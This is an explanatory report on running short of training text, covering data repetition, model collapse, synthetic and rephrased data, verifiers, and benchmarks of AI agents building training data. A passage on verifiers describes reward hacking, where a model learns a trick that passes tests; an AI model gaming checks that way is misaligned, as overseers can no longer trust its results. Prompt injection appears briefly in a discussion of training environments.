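For a few years developers took their rule for repeating data from a 2023 study led by Niklas Muennighoff, which found that up to about four epochs, or passes over the data, are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. After that, each further pass adds less. The study's scaling law treats repeated tokens as a shrinking fraction of fresh ones. That fraction never falls below zero, so under this law another pass can be useless but never harmful. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team knew of runs in which more passes did harm and left most of them out when fitting the law.

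Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on text from Common Crawl, for 1 to 16 passes. For each size they also trained models on different amounts of fresh text, which gave them a curve for comparison. Suppose four passes over 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 3.4 billion fresh ones. The 3 billion repeated tokens then did the work of 2.4 billion fresh ones, so each was worth 0.8 of a fresh token. In general, with U distinct tokens and D tokens in total,

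η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

where U_eq is the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss and η is the average value of a repeated token.

A second pass was nearly as good as fresh text in every case, with η between 0.87 and 1.02. What happened later depended on how many tokens the model saw for each parameter, counting repeats. At 5 tokens per parameter, eight passes brought η down to zero or below, while at 300 it was still about 0.65. Chai and Xiong call the number of passes at which η reaches one half the critical epoch count:

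R_c ≈ 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

The limit is about five passes over the same text at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. The rule of four passes was therefore too strict for the small models trained on many tokens per parameter that many developers now make.

These results support the repetition factor of 3 to 5 that Villalobos and colleagues assumed in their estimate of the text stock. If repeat passes are worth, on average, half as much as the first, five passes make a text worth 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 times its size, and ten make it worth 5.5 times. The agreement is encouraging, but the results come from very small models.

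Repetition can also do damage. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Compared with using fresh text throughout, the added loss was approximately

ΔL = 0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) · N/U

in bits per byte, with R for the number of passes and N for all the model's parameters. For a model with 20 distinct tokens per parameter, four passes add about 0.003. With one distinct token per parameter, 16 passes add about 0.37, more than a hundred times as much.

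The same formula helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition better or worse than small ones. If the amount of distinct text stays the same, a larger model has less of it per parameter. Given 1 billion distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong's 127-million-parameter model did best with about 15 passes, while their 2-billion-parameter model did best with 4. If the text grows in proportion to the model, the best number of passes hardly changes. So if models keep growing while human text does not, repetition will help them less and less. With half a billion distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves reach their lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Within the range they tested, using more compute for a larger model or more passes only raises the loss.

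The type of text and the order of the repeats matter too. Repeating each part of the corpus several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out. Predictable text lost its value sooner than varied text, but good text may tolerate more passes. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites gains from up to 12 passes over generated text in the training of Microsoft's Phi-4. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models learned more from repeating a small, strictly filtered corpus well over four times than from unrepeated, randomly selected web text. A 1-billion-parameter model gained another 2 points on average when its training on the filtered text went from 100 to 200 billion tokens. This advantage may not persist in much larger models, since larger models eventually did better on unfiltered text in experiments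 by Mohri and colleagues.

### Learning more from each token

People need far less language than today's models do. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that a person of college age has experienced about 350 million words. Qwen3's training set is about 80,000 times larger. The comparison is a little unfair, since people learn words from what is going on around them and a language model gets only the text. Still, it suggests that text is running short partly because current learning algorithms aren't good enough. Researchers can test this in BabyLM, a contest for language models with human-scale training sets. The 2026 study used BabyLM's newest corpus, which has 150 million tokens.

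Chai and Xiong kept the training algorithm fixed, so their limits apply only to that algorithm. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go on a fixed set of text if compute were unlimited. They think this will probably be the situation soon, because compute for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by about 3%.

Kim and colleagues first increased weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so discourages a model from using large weights to memorize individual passages. Developers usually set it to 0.1, a value that goes back to GPT-3. On 200 million tokens of web text, they found that the best setting was 0.8 for a 150-million-parameter model and 3.2 for the two largest models. With these settings, overfitting no longer kept the loss from falling steadily as models grew.

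Kim and colleagues then trained ensembles, groups of models with the same design but different random starting weights and orders of training text. To predict a token, they averaged the models' outputs. They favour the explanation that a passage usually contains several clues to what comes next, and that a single model tends to learn only some of them, while separately trained models learn different ones. For the same reason, the members of an ensemble did best with more passes and less weight decay than a single model. Each overfits a little, and averaging removes much of the error. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

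The table shows how much more text the ordinary recipe would need to match each result, even after tuning its number of passes and model size:

| Method, on 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Saving in text at that loss | Largest measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipe | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29-fold | 2.09-fold |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17-fold | 3.75-fold |

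The measured savings are more trustworthy than the estimated ones, which assume infinitely large models and, in the last row, infinitely many of them. The 3.75-fold saving came from five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. Together they have 35 parameters for every token of text, about 700 times as many as Chinchilla's rule recommends, so the method saves text by using a lot of compute.

The finished model can be much smaller than the ensemble that helps train it. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on both real and generated text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over a single model.

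It is uncertain whether the savings would hold for a large laboratory. They stayed at about the same level when Kim and colleagues increased the text from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, but Qwen3's training set is over 20,000 times larger than that. Even a full fivefold saving would postpone the shortage by less than two years if demand for text kept growing 2.4-fold a year. Kim and colleagues also reported a 17.5-fold saving from further training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion. But the single model used another team's standard settings. On the smaller dataset, a single model scored 30.6% with those settings and 35.8% with better ones, so a good part of the saving came from replacing poor settings.

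Diffusion language models deal with repeated text by changing the training objective. An ordinary model predicts the same next tokens on every pass through a text, while a common kind of diffusion model fills in tokens hidden at random, so its task changes each time. According to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), teams led by Prabhudesai and Ni found that such models overfit much less over many passes, plausibly because of this variety. The 2026 study tries to get the same benefit for ordinary models by training them on altered versions of each text while they still predict from left to right. Chai and Xiong tried a milder form of variation, splitting the same words into different tokens on each pass. This helped only when they repeated the text many times, and it produced more tokens, which took more compute to process.

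The published accounts of these methods credit only human researchers, but some of the work would have been easy to hand over to AI agents. Kim and colleagues found their weight-decay settings by raising or lowering one hyperparameter at a time until no single change helped, which a simple program can do. That search alone roughly halved the amount of text needed. An agent that only tuned hyperparameters could have found the same settings, but it would not have come up with ensembles or a diffusion objective.

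## What happens when models learn from text that models wrote?

Developers who run short of human text can have a model write more, and many already do. In a self-improvement loop, this would be the simplest way to get training data, because each model could write the text for its successor. The best-known objection is model collapse, the loss of rare content and variety when developers repeatedly train models on models' output.

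### A bell curve that shrinks

The effect appears even in a model with only two adjustable numbers. Suppose some measurements follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Draw n of them and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average x̄, and the fitted variance is

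s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

On average this comes out slightly too small, because the sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean. In symbols,

Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of nσ² and the second has one of σ², which leaves (n − 1)σ². Dividing by n gives an expected variance of (1 − 1/n)σ². Now throw the measurements away, draw n new ones from the fitted curve and fit again. Every round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after t rounds

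E[s_t²] = (1 − 1/n)^t · σ²

For n = 100 and t = 100, 37% of the original variance remains on average. Most chains of refits retain less, with a median of about 13%, but a few retain much more by chance and raise the average.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average variance over all chains now stays constant, but changes within each chain compound, so a variance that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of where it began.

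Rare content disappears first. If a word makes up one millionth of a corpus, a new sample of a million words will omit it 37% of the time. A model trained only on this sample would never write the word, so no later generation could recover it. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Besides sampling, collapse can happen because a model is too simple to represent its data or learns it imperfectly, and each generation passes these errors on to the next.

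### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta already trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned it on a set of Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on that material from 115 to 34. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a value of 34 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The fine-tuned model was then given each block of 64 tokens in the training set and generated the next 64. The team trained the next generation on these continuations and repeated the process.

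Perplexity on real articles got worse. In *Position*, a critical review of the research on collapse, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report that in an earlier version of the study, perplexity rose, fell back a little and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The samples look worse than one would expect from these figures. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the study's researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

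Two choices made this a harsh test. In the main version, each generation trained on none of the original articles. The models also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so removes variety before the next round of training begins. In a later experiment, test error rose faster when the models favoured probable tokens more strongly, which supports the second concern.

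### Keeping the old data

The main reply to Shumailov's team is a later experiment in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024). Existing text remains on the internet after a model is trained, so they compared replacing the training set with each model's output against adding that output to everything collected so far, including the original text. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each generation write as much text as the collection contained.

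The loss on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next at every model size when generated text replaced the old text, but stayed the same or fell when the text accumulated. The accumulating models had larger training sets, so the team also tried replacing the old text with ever larger amounts of purely generated text. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so it was keeping the original data that prevented the decline.

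A simple regression shows why. Start with T examples that have d inputs each and labels containing random noise of variance σ². Fit a linear formula, use it to relabel the same inputs, add fresh noise and fit again. Each set of labels introduces an error of expected size

e = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

If new labels replace old ones, the errors add up, and the nth model has an error of n · e. If the labels accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fit by only 1/i as much. Squaring this gives

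error = e · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ e · π²/6

After 100 rounds, the error has grown by a factor of 100 under replacement and 1.63 under accumulation. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, point out that statisticians knew part of this before anyone used the term "model collapse". In 2020, Awan and Cai showed that an estimate from a fitted model's output has twice the variance of one from the real data, as the replacement formula gives for n = 2.

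A bounded error is still a poor result for self-improvement. The hundredth model in this calculation has 100 times as much data as the first, but its error is 63% larger. With 100 times as much real data, its error would have been less than a hundredth of the first model's. The language models did better than the formula, but they also trained for more steps as their data grew, and TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for small children, is an easy test. In a third experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces. The models kept getting slowly worse even when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

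### How small a share does harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion, which is that a generated share of as little as 1% can stop larger datasets from improving a model. They too study regression, but their generated labels follow a formula that differs from the true one by a fixed amount. Suppose that real data follow y = 2x and generated data follow y = 2.5x. If a tenth of the examples are generated, the fitted slope settles at 2.05, and adding more of the same mixture never moves it back to 2. In the limit of very large datasets, the extra error is

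ζ ≈ p² · m

where p is the generated share and m is the extra error that purely generated data would cause. A share of one half therefore adds a quarter of m and a share of 10% adds a hundredth. At 1%, the added error is one ten-thousandth of m. It is a floor that more data can't remove, but many models would never get close enough to it to notice.

Gerstgrasser's models didn't hit such a floor because each generator had learned from the accumulated data, so its mistakes would shrink as the data grew. Which assumption fits language models better depends on whether the generator has lasting biases, and it probably has some. But Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from that of the test, so human-written patents are synthetic data for a model tested on conversation. Their theorem is therefore about mixing in data that doesn't match the test distribution,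 a problem developers have always had.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 publications. Some researchers mean any increase in error, others mean error that grows without limit, and others mean the loss of rare content. One team trained an image generator on a growing mixture of real and generated faces. Its error had doubled by the fifth round, then levelled off. The team reported a collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents one.

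Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely as long as developers keep their real data and continue to improve their filters. In the simplest mathematical model, the number of generations of training before all outputs become identical is proportional to the size of the dataset, so with today's stock of text it would take trillions of generations. But rare content can disappear in the first generation, and the researchers expect future models to lose some of it, though they can't say how much or how soon. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats the warning that even a small share of generated text can cause collapse, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) states that enough human data prevents it and treats the required amount as an open question.

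### Can processing add information?

For a self-improvement loop, avoiding damage is not enough. Each generation's text has to teach the next one something new, and a theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to rule this out. It states that no processing of data can add information about whatever the data came from. Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate can make a digit easier to read, but it can't bring back a digit that the blur erased. Let X be the task that a model should learn, D its training data and Z the trained model. Then

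I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a model that writes its successor's entire training set. The successor can know at most as much about the task as its predecessor did, and in practice it will know less, because samples are finite and training is imperfect.

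Li and colleagues saw something similar in their own work on a judge, a model that decides whether answers follow a user's wishes, which it had to infer from the conversation. The team trained the judge repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts, and it accepted fewer and fewer answers until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers never changed. Each critique looked reasonable on its own. The team gives no figures for this case, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

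The theorem applies only to a closed loop, into which nothing new about the task enters. If a test suite, a proof checker, a simulator or a fixed teacher affects what the successor learns, the limit becomes

I(X; Z_next) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z)

where Z is the current model and S is the outside signal. The last term is what the signal reveals about the task beyond what the model already knows. Random sampling contributes nothing to it, but sampling gives the signal different attempts to choose between. The signal must also stay independent of the model. A judge that learns from the model it judges can drift along with it, and then the loop has closed again.

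Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, find a different weakness in the argument. Standard information theory assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. For such a learner, the rules of chess contain all of chess strategy, because it could work out every possible game. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, started with the rules, used no human games and became superhuman. By the standard measures it learned almost nothing, since a short program can state both the rules and the training method. Finzi and colleagues consider this clearly wrong and propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. Random characters have almost no epiplexity, because the loss hardly falls however long the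 model trains on them. Computation can increase epiplexity, for instance when a simple simulation runs until recognizable patterns form.

This also explains how a model can learn so much from a verifier as simple as a proof checker. The checker's program determines whether a proof is valid, so a learner with unlimited computing power that had read the program would learn nothing from its verdicts. A real model can't work out most of the verdicts by itself, so it can learn from them. Similarly, restating a difficult page adds no facts, but it may put them in a form that a small model can learn from. Epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful, as Finzi and colleagues stress, so only experiments can show which generated data help.

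### Rewriting what people wrote

The mildest form of generated data is a rewrite of an existing page. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study from Meta, compared natural web text, rephrased web text and generated textbooks by training more than 1,000 models. Models trained on rephrased text alone learned no faster than those trained on natural text. But models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Mixtures containing generated textbooks showed some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts, but rephrased text did not. A plausible reason is that a rewrite takes its content from a human page, while a textbook generated from scratch contains only what the model tends to produce.

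In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a team at Carnegie Mellon University tested how much rewriting can add to a limited supply of text. They trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters, giving each only a tenth of the text that Chinchilla's rule recommends. Two generators rephrased and reformatted this text. The team trained the generators with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for quality, faithfulness to the source and how much their output helped the model in training. Whenever that model stopped improving, the team updated the generators to target what it had not yet learned. The rewrites were worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as plain repetition of the same text, and the two larger models outperformed models trained on an equivalent amount of fresh text.

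If new facts from the generator caused these gains, a larger generator should produce better text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found almost no benefit from generators with more than a billion parameters for most kinds of rewriting. The choice of prompt mattered most, and structured teaching formats worked better than simple paraphrases. This fits the idea that models benefit from seeing familiar material in a form that is easier to learn from. Restatement may not explain all of the gain in the Carnegie Mellon experiment, because the rewards there added a signal from outside the text.

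The studies found different best mixtures of natural and generated text. Meta's researchers arrived at about 30% rephrased text, but in the 2026 study scores peaked at 60% to 80% generated text. Models scored 16.8 at that peak, compared with 13.8 without generated text, and every share from 10% to 90% helped. The results may differ partly because Meta's team measured the loss in predicting text, while the later team measured test scores, which teaching formats are more likely to improve. Both teams still needed natural text, which in the 2026 study preserved common-sense reasoning and variety of language.

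### Learning from a stronger model

Generated text can also carry new knowledge when the generator has more knowledge than the student. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion generated tokens based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A frontier model (one of the most capable available) first wrote examples of answers and reasoning. The team trained a smaller model on these examples, then used it to produce answers in bulk to questions that another model wrote. Each question and answer had to draw on a particular Wikipedia passage, and about a fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply.

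Model-written text can lack variety even in the first generation, without any repeated training. When the team prompted a single large model with rotating instructions, its questions kept repeating the same few phrasings and formats. The team therefore fine-tuned a separate model to write the questions and drew six properties of each one at random, including its type, difficulty, language and the kind of person asking.

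To test SYNTH as training data, the team trained three models with the same 600-million-parameter design on about 157 billion tokens each. One was trained on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents. The last two couldn't answer multiple-choice questions in a valid format, so the team also trained them for three passes over about 100 million tokens of conversations and test questions. The SYNTH model still outscored them by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. Removing the reasoning from SYNTH while keeping its questions and answers lowered scores by 2.3 points on the open-ended tests and made almost no difference on the multiple-choice tests.

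The Wikipedia model went through its text about 17 times, so it had many chances to learn the facts in the seed articles. That much repetition may have hurt its performance, but the model trained on PDFs made only 1.2 passes and did about as badly. SYNTH's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the form of the material and from what the stronger models added. Practice may also have helped, because SYNTH's model trained entirely on questions and answers, which made up only about 0.2% of the other two models' training.

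The model trained on SYNTH scored 4.7 points below a Qwen3 model of similar size on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below it on open-ended ones, though Qwen3's training set was about 230 times as large. This comparison leaves out the text and computation used to train the models that wrote SYNTH. The result therefore shows how little text and computation it can take to pass knowledge from large models to small ones, but not how much it takes to create that knowledge. The model also lagged well behind on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, as expected after training on so few articles.

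Developers use distillation widely. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) notes that large companies train their cheaper models on the output of their best ones, and that Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on its models' output without permission. Ordinary distillation is of limited use to the laboratory with the strongest model, because the teacher's signal adds information only while the teacher has learned something that the student hasn't. To go further, the laboratory has to make the teacher better than any single model it could train directly, for example by averaging several models in an ensemble, as Kim and colleagues did, or by giving the teacher much more time for each answer.

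### Answers that a program can check

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model can produce training data better than its average output. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. If it makes 100 attempts at each of 10,000 such problems and a verifier keeps those that pass, the result is about 10,000 correct solutions. Training on them makes the model solve such problems more often, and it can then move on to harder ones. Developers can also skip the dataset and use the verifier's scores to update the weights directly, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

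Li and colleagues list the successes of this approach. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof's verifier was Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In programming, developers run the generated code against tests. These results are impressive, but a list of successes can't show how often such loops stall, or how much of the gain came from the verifier rather than the search for solutions.

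The information formula gives an idea of how much a verdict can teach. If a model's attempt passes with probability q, the verdict carries

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. That is one bit when q is one half, 0.08 bits when q is one in a hundred, and nothing when the model always succeeds or always fails. GRPO's update likewise vanishes when all the attempts at a problem get the same score. A verifier is therefore useful only with a steady supply of problems that the model can sometimes solve.

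One bit is little information for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long. Human text at a loss of 2 carries almost three bits per token, but most of those bits concern the choice of words rather than whether an answer is right. Li and colleagues argue that a verdict of right or wrong generalizes better because it accepts every correct solution, whatever its wording. They add that training tends to pick up the simplest pattern that earns the reward. If a trick that passes the tests is simpler than the skill being tested, the model will learn the trick, a failure known as reward hacking.

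Even when a model doesn't exploit their flaws, imperfect verifiers do the most damage where the model is weakest. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 1% of the accepted programs are wrong. If it is right only 1% of the time, about half of them are. A training loop that moves to increasingly hard problems therefore needs increasingly accurate verifiers. Random errors largely cancel out over many updates, according to Li and colleagues, but errors that always favour the same kind of wrong answer add up.

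### Playing against oneself

Self-play can also supply problems of the right difficulty. AlphaZero played chess against itself. Before each move, a search looked ahead through many possible continuations and usually found a better move than the neural network would have chosen alone. The network then trained to imitate the search and to predict who would win. As it improved, its opponent improved equally, so the result of each game stayed uncertain and therefore informative. According to Transformer, AlphaZero needed four hours of training to master chess.

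Chess is unusually well suited to learning from self-generated data, because the rules determine every position and winner exactly and a computer can play millions of games without real-world input. Mathematics comes close, since a model can pose its own problems and keep those whose answers check out. In chess, the goal of winning settles which positions are worth exploring. A proof checker, however, accepts trivial theorems as readily as deep ones, so a model needs another way to choose which problems are worth posing.

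The record outside games is less encouraging. Transformer cites a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers critical of AI hype. The cars improved through repeated attempts, much as AlphaZero did, but progress took decades because safety and practical constraints slowed each round.

### Where no verifier exists

Much valuable work has no quick test of success. A court may take years to decide whether a legal argument was sound, nobody can replay a company's history to check a strategic decision, and the value of a research question may become clear only after others have built on the answer. A model can judge such work, preferably against fixed criteria, but its judgement then limits what the trained model can learn. Simulation has a similar problem. Sceptics quoted by Transformer point out that today's models don't understand messy real-world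 settings well enough to generate realistic data about them, and won't understand them better until they have such data.

Laboratories therefore pay people to build training environments. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds them for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that the main constraint is human expertise. He gave the example of an environment that trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as a web page. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to write the tasks, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Less skilled workers can't easily replace them, because weak attacks would teach a model to resist only weak attacks.

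Recording experts at work might be quicker, but McIntyre considers such recordings too unstructured for current training methods. A video of a lawyer drafting a contract shows one way to do the job but provides no way to score a model's different draft. He thinks this could change eventually, but warns that anyone who tries to scale up too fast will "just produce slop". McIntyre sells these environments, so he has an interest in their being hard to make. But leading AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, which they would be unlikely to do if their own models could already produce an adequate substitute.

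## How well do AI agents improve training data?

Laboratories now pay experts to find a model's weaknesses, create training material that addresses them and check the result. In 2026 several research teams tested whether AI agents can take over this work. The agents usually improved the model they were given, sometimes by a lot, but rarely made steady progress from one attempt to the next. Much of their training material also came from stronger models.

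### Changing the data and little else

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the most controlled of these tests and the data-side counterpart of AI4AI-Bench. An agent receives a description of a benchmark, public example tasks and records of how the target model fails. It decides what the model should learn, builds a set of training examples and submits them with a few permitted training settings. A shared service fine-tunes the model using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Another service tests the new version and returns its score and transcripts of its attempts. The agent then revises the data and tries again from the same starting point. At the end, it chooses one version for a final evaluation.

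The target was a base model, meaning one that has been through pretraining only, from the Qwen3.5 family. It has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Each run had 16 hours and a training budget of $500. Meng and colleagues compared four agents: Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's Codex running the Sol or Terra version of GPT-5.6. The six benchmarks were three sets of software repairs, one of tasks at a computer's command line, one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and one of competition mathematics (AIME). The final scores, in per cent, were:

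| Benchmark | Untrained model | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 46 | 35 | 33 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7 | 5 | 22 | 15 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61 | 56 | 52 | 65 | 64 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 41 | 49 | 53 | 33 |

Twenty of the 24 results are above the untrained model's score and four are below it. The gains on SWE-bench Verified are far too large to be luck, but the GPQA gains of 3 and 4 points could be, because a score near 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. Each result comes from a single run. The agents also chose their best version using the same tasks as the final evaluation, so the table can't show how well the gains carry over to new tasks.

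### Do the agents learn from feedback?

In 14 of the 24 runs (58%), a later version scored higher than the agent's first valid one. Of the 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score, 18 (78%) ended with a lower score and the other five matched their best. Meng and colleagues conclude that agents can make useful discoveries but don't reliably turn feedback into further gains.

Both percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison to chance. If an agent learned nothing and its n attempts differed only at random, each attempt would be equally likely to be the best, so a later one would beat the first with probability 1 − 1/n. The runs had a median of 4.5 valid attempts, which puts that probability at 75 to 80%, or somewhat less if ties are common. The observed 58% is therefore no evidence of learning. The 78% is not strong evidence against learning, because an agent that continues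 after its best attempt can only match it or do worse, and one that stops after disappointing results will usually end below its best.

The size of individual jumps is more informative. On AIME, the model never scored above 15% when trained on any of Sonnet 5's first eight versions of the data, but it scored 55% with the ninth. Chance can't plausibly explain a jump that large. However, the model scored 30% before training on any of Sonnet 5's data, so the first eight versions had made it worse.

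Meng and colleagues noticed four habits in the stronger runs. The agents identified the right weakness, checked their data against stronger evidence than a model's judgment, trained the behaviour that the benchmark rewards, and kept their best version when later ones did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's run on SWE-bench Pro showed all four. The agent started with recorded software repairs that had worked when executed, and its first version scored 3%. In response to the failed attempts, it added training on reviewing, verifying and submitting the final edit, and the score rose in steps to 8%. It then chose a version trained on real submissions from successful repairs, which scored 9%, over one trained on artificial examples of finishing a task, which scored 7%.

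The difference between 7% and 9% on 100 tasks is only two repairs. The contrast is clearer on SWE-bench Verified, where a model trained on data focused on the final action scored 39%. A version trained on every turn scored 8%, less than the model scored before this training. Other training settings also differed, so the choice of turns may not explain the whole gap.

More thinking by the agent may also help. When Meng and colleagues raised Sonnet 5's reasoning effort from high to maximum on SWE-bench Verified, it built a set of 149 records instead of 50, and the trained model's final score rose from 35% to 52%, though each result again comes from a single run. Even the 50 records were enough to raise the model's score from 12% to 35%. So few records can hardly have taught the model much programming, and more likely taught it to use skills from pretraining in the format the benchmark requires.

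### Writing one task at a time

A score for a whole dataset doesn't tell which examples were any good. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, therefore judge single tasks and do no training at all, much as a data company inspects each item before delivery. The agent sees an existing task and six attempts at it by the target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Within 45 minutes, it has to write one new task with a working environment and a verifier. The target model then tries the new task six times, and the score is

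score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight defects, such as a verifier that never checks the answer, or if it only changes the names and numbers in the original task. Difficulty is 1 if the target model succeeds in one to four of its six attempts, a range in which it can learn from the verifier's verdicts, and 0 otherwise. Quality measures how many of the target model's typical behaviours on the original task, including its mistakes, also appear on the new one. A separate model lists these behaviours in advance, and the agent never sees the list.

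None of the five agents scored above 0.184 out of 1, mainly because only 15 to 25% of their tasks fell in the required difficulty range. Tasks that fell in that range and passed the gate had average quality scores of 0.70 to 0.97. The agents could identify where the target model went wrong, but they couldn't predict how often it would fail on a new task. The test also somewhat understates their ability, because a task that the model solves half the time will miss the range one time in eight by chance.

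The only sure way to calibrate a task is to run the target model on it and adjust, which takes time. When Luo and colleagues gave the best agent, Kimi K3, 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The cost per usable task rose only from $11.88 to $12.62, not counting the target model's attempts or the judge. At that price, 10,000 tasks would cost about $120,000, which is little compared with what laboratories spend on outside data. However, nobody has yet trained a model on these tasks to test whether they fix the weaknesses they target.

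DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the five agents, so in those runs it wrote tasks for itself. It placed the most tasks in the right difficulty range, 12, but only 5 of them passed the gate, so it had the lowest score. Luo and colleagues think its tasks stayed too close to the originals, which is the easiest way to get the difficulty right.

### Improving several skills at once

Training data that improves a model in one subject can make it worse in another. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents try to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming together. The agents searched the public datasets on Hugging Face and chose what to keep, rather than writing examples themselves. They also set a few hyperparameters, while the rest of the LoRA training stayed fixed. They had five rounds of up to 15 million tokens each and could start each round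 from any earlier version of the model. After every round they saw the scores on one set of questions, but the reported results come from a second set that they never saw.

On those hidden questions, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across three base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised them by 0.6, and CheetahClaw, an open agent running a small DeepSeek model, lowered them by 0.3. Wang and colleagues also report the best result as a relative gain of 9.2%, but that measure gives heavy weight to subjects where the base model started with a low score. By the same measure, even CheetahClaw gained 2.9%.

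The largest single gain was in medicine, where one model rose from 24% to 38%. This model had often failed to end its answers with an option letter, so part of the gain came from learning the answer format. Mathematics scores mostly fell. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the best round came before the last, a pattern also seen in RSIBench-Data.

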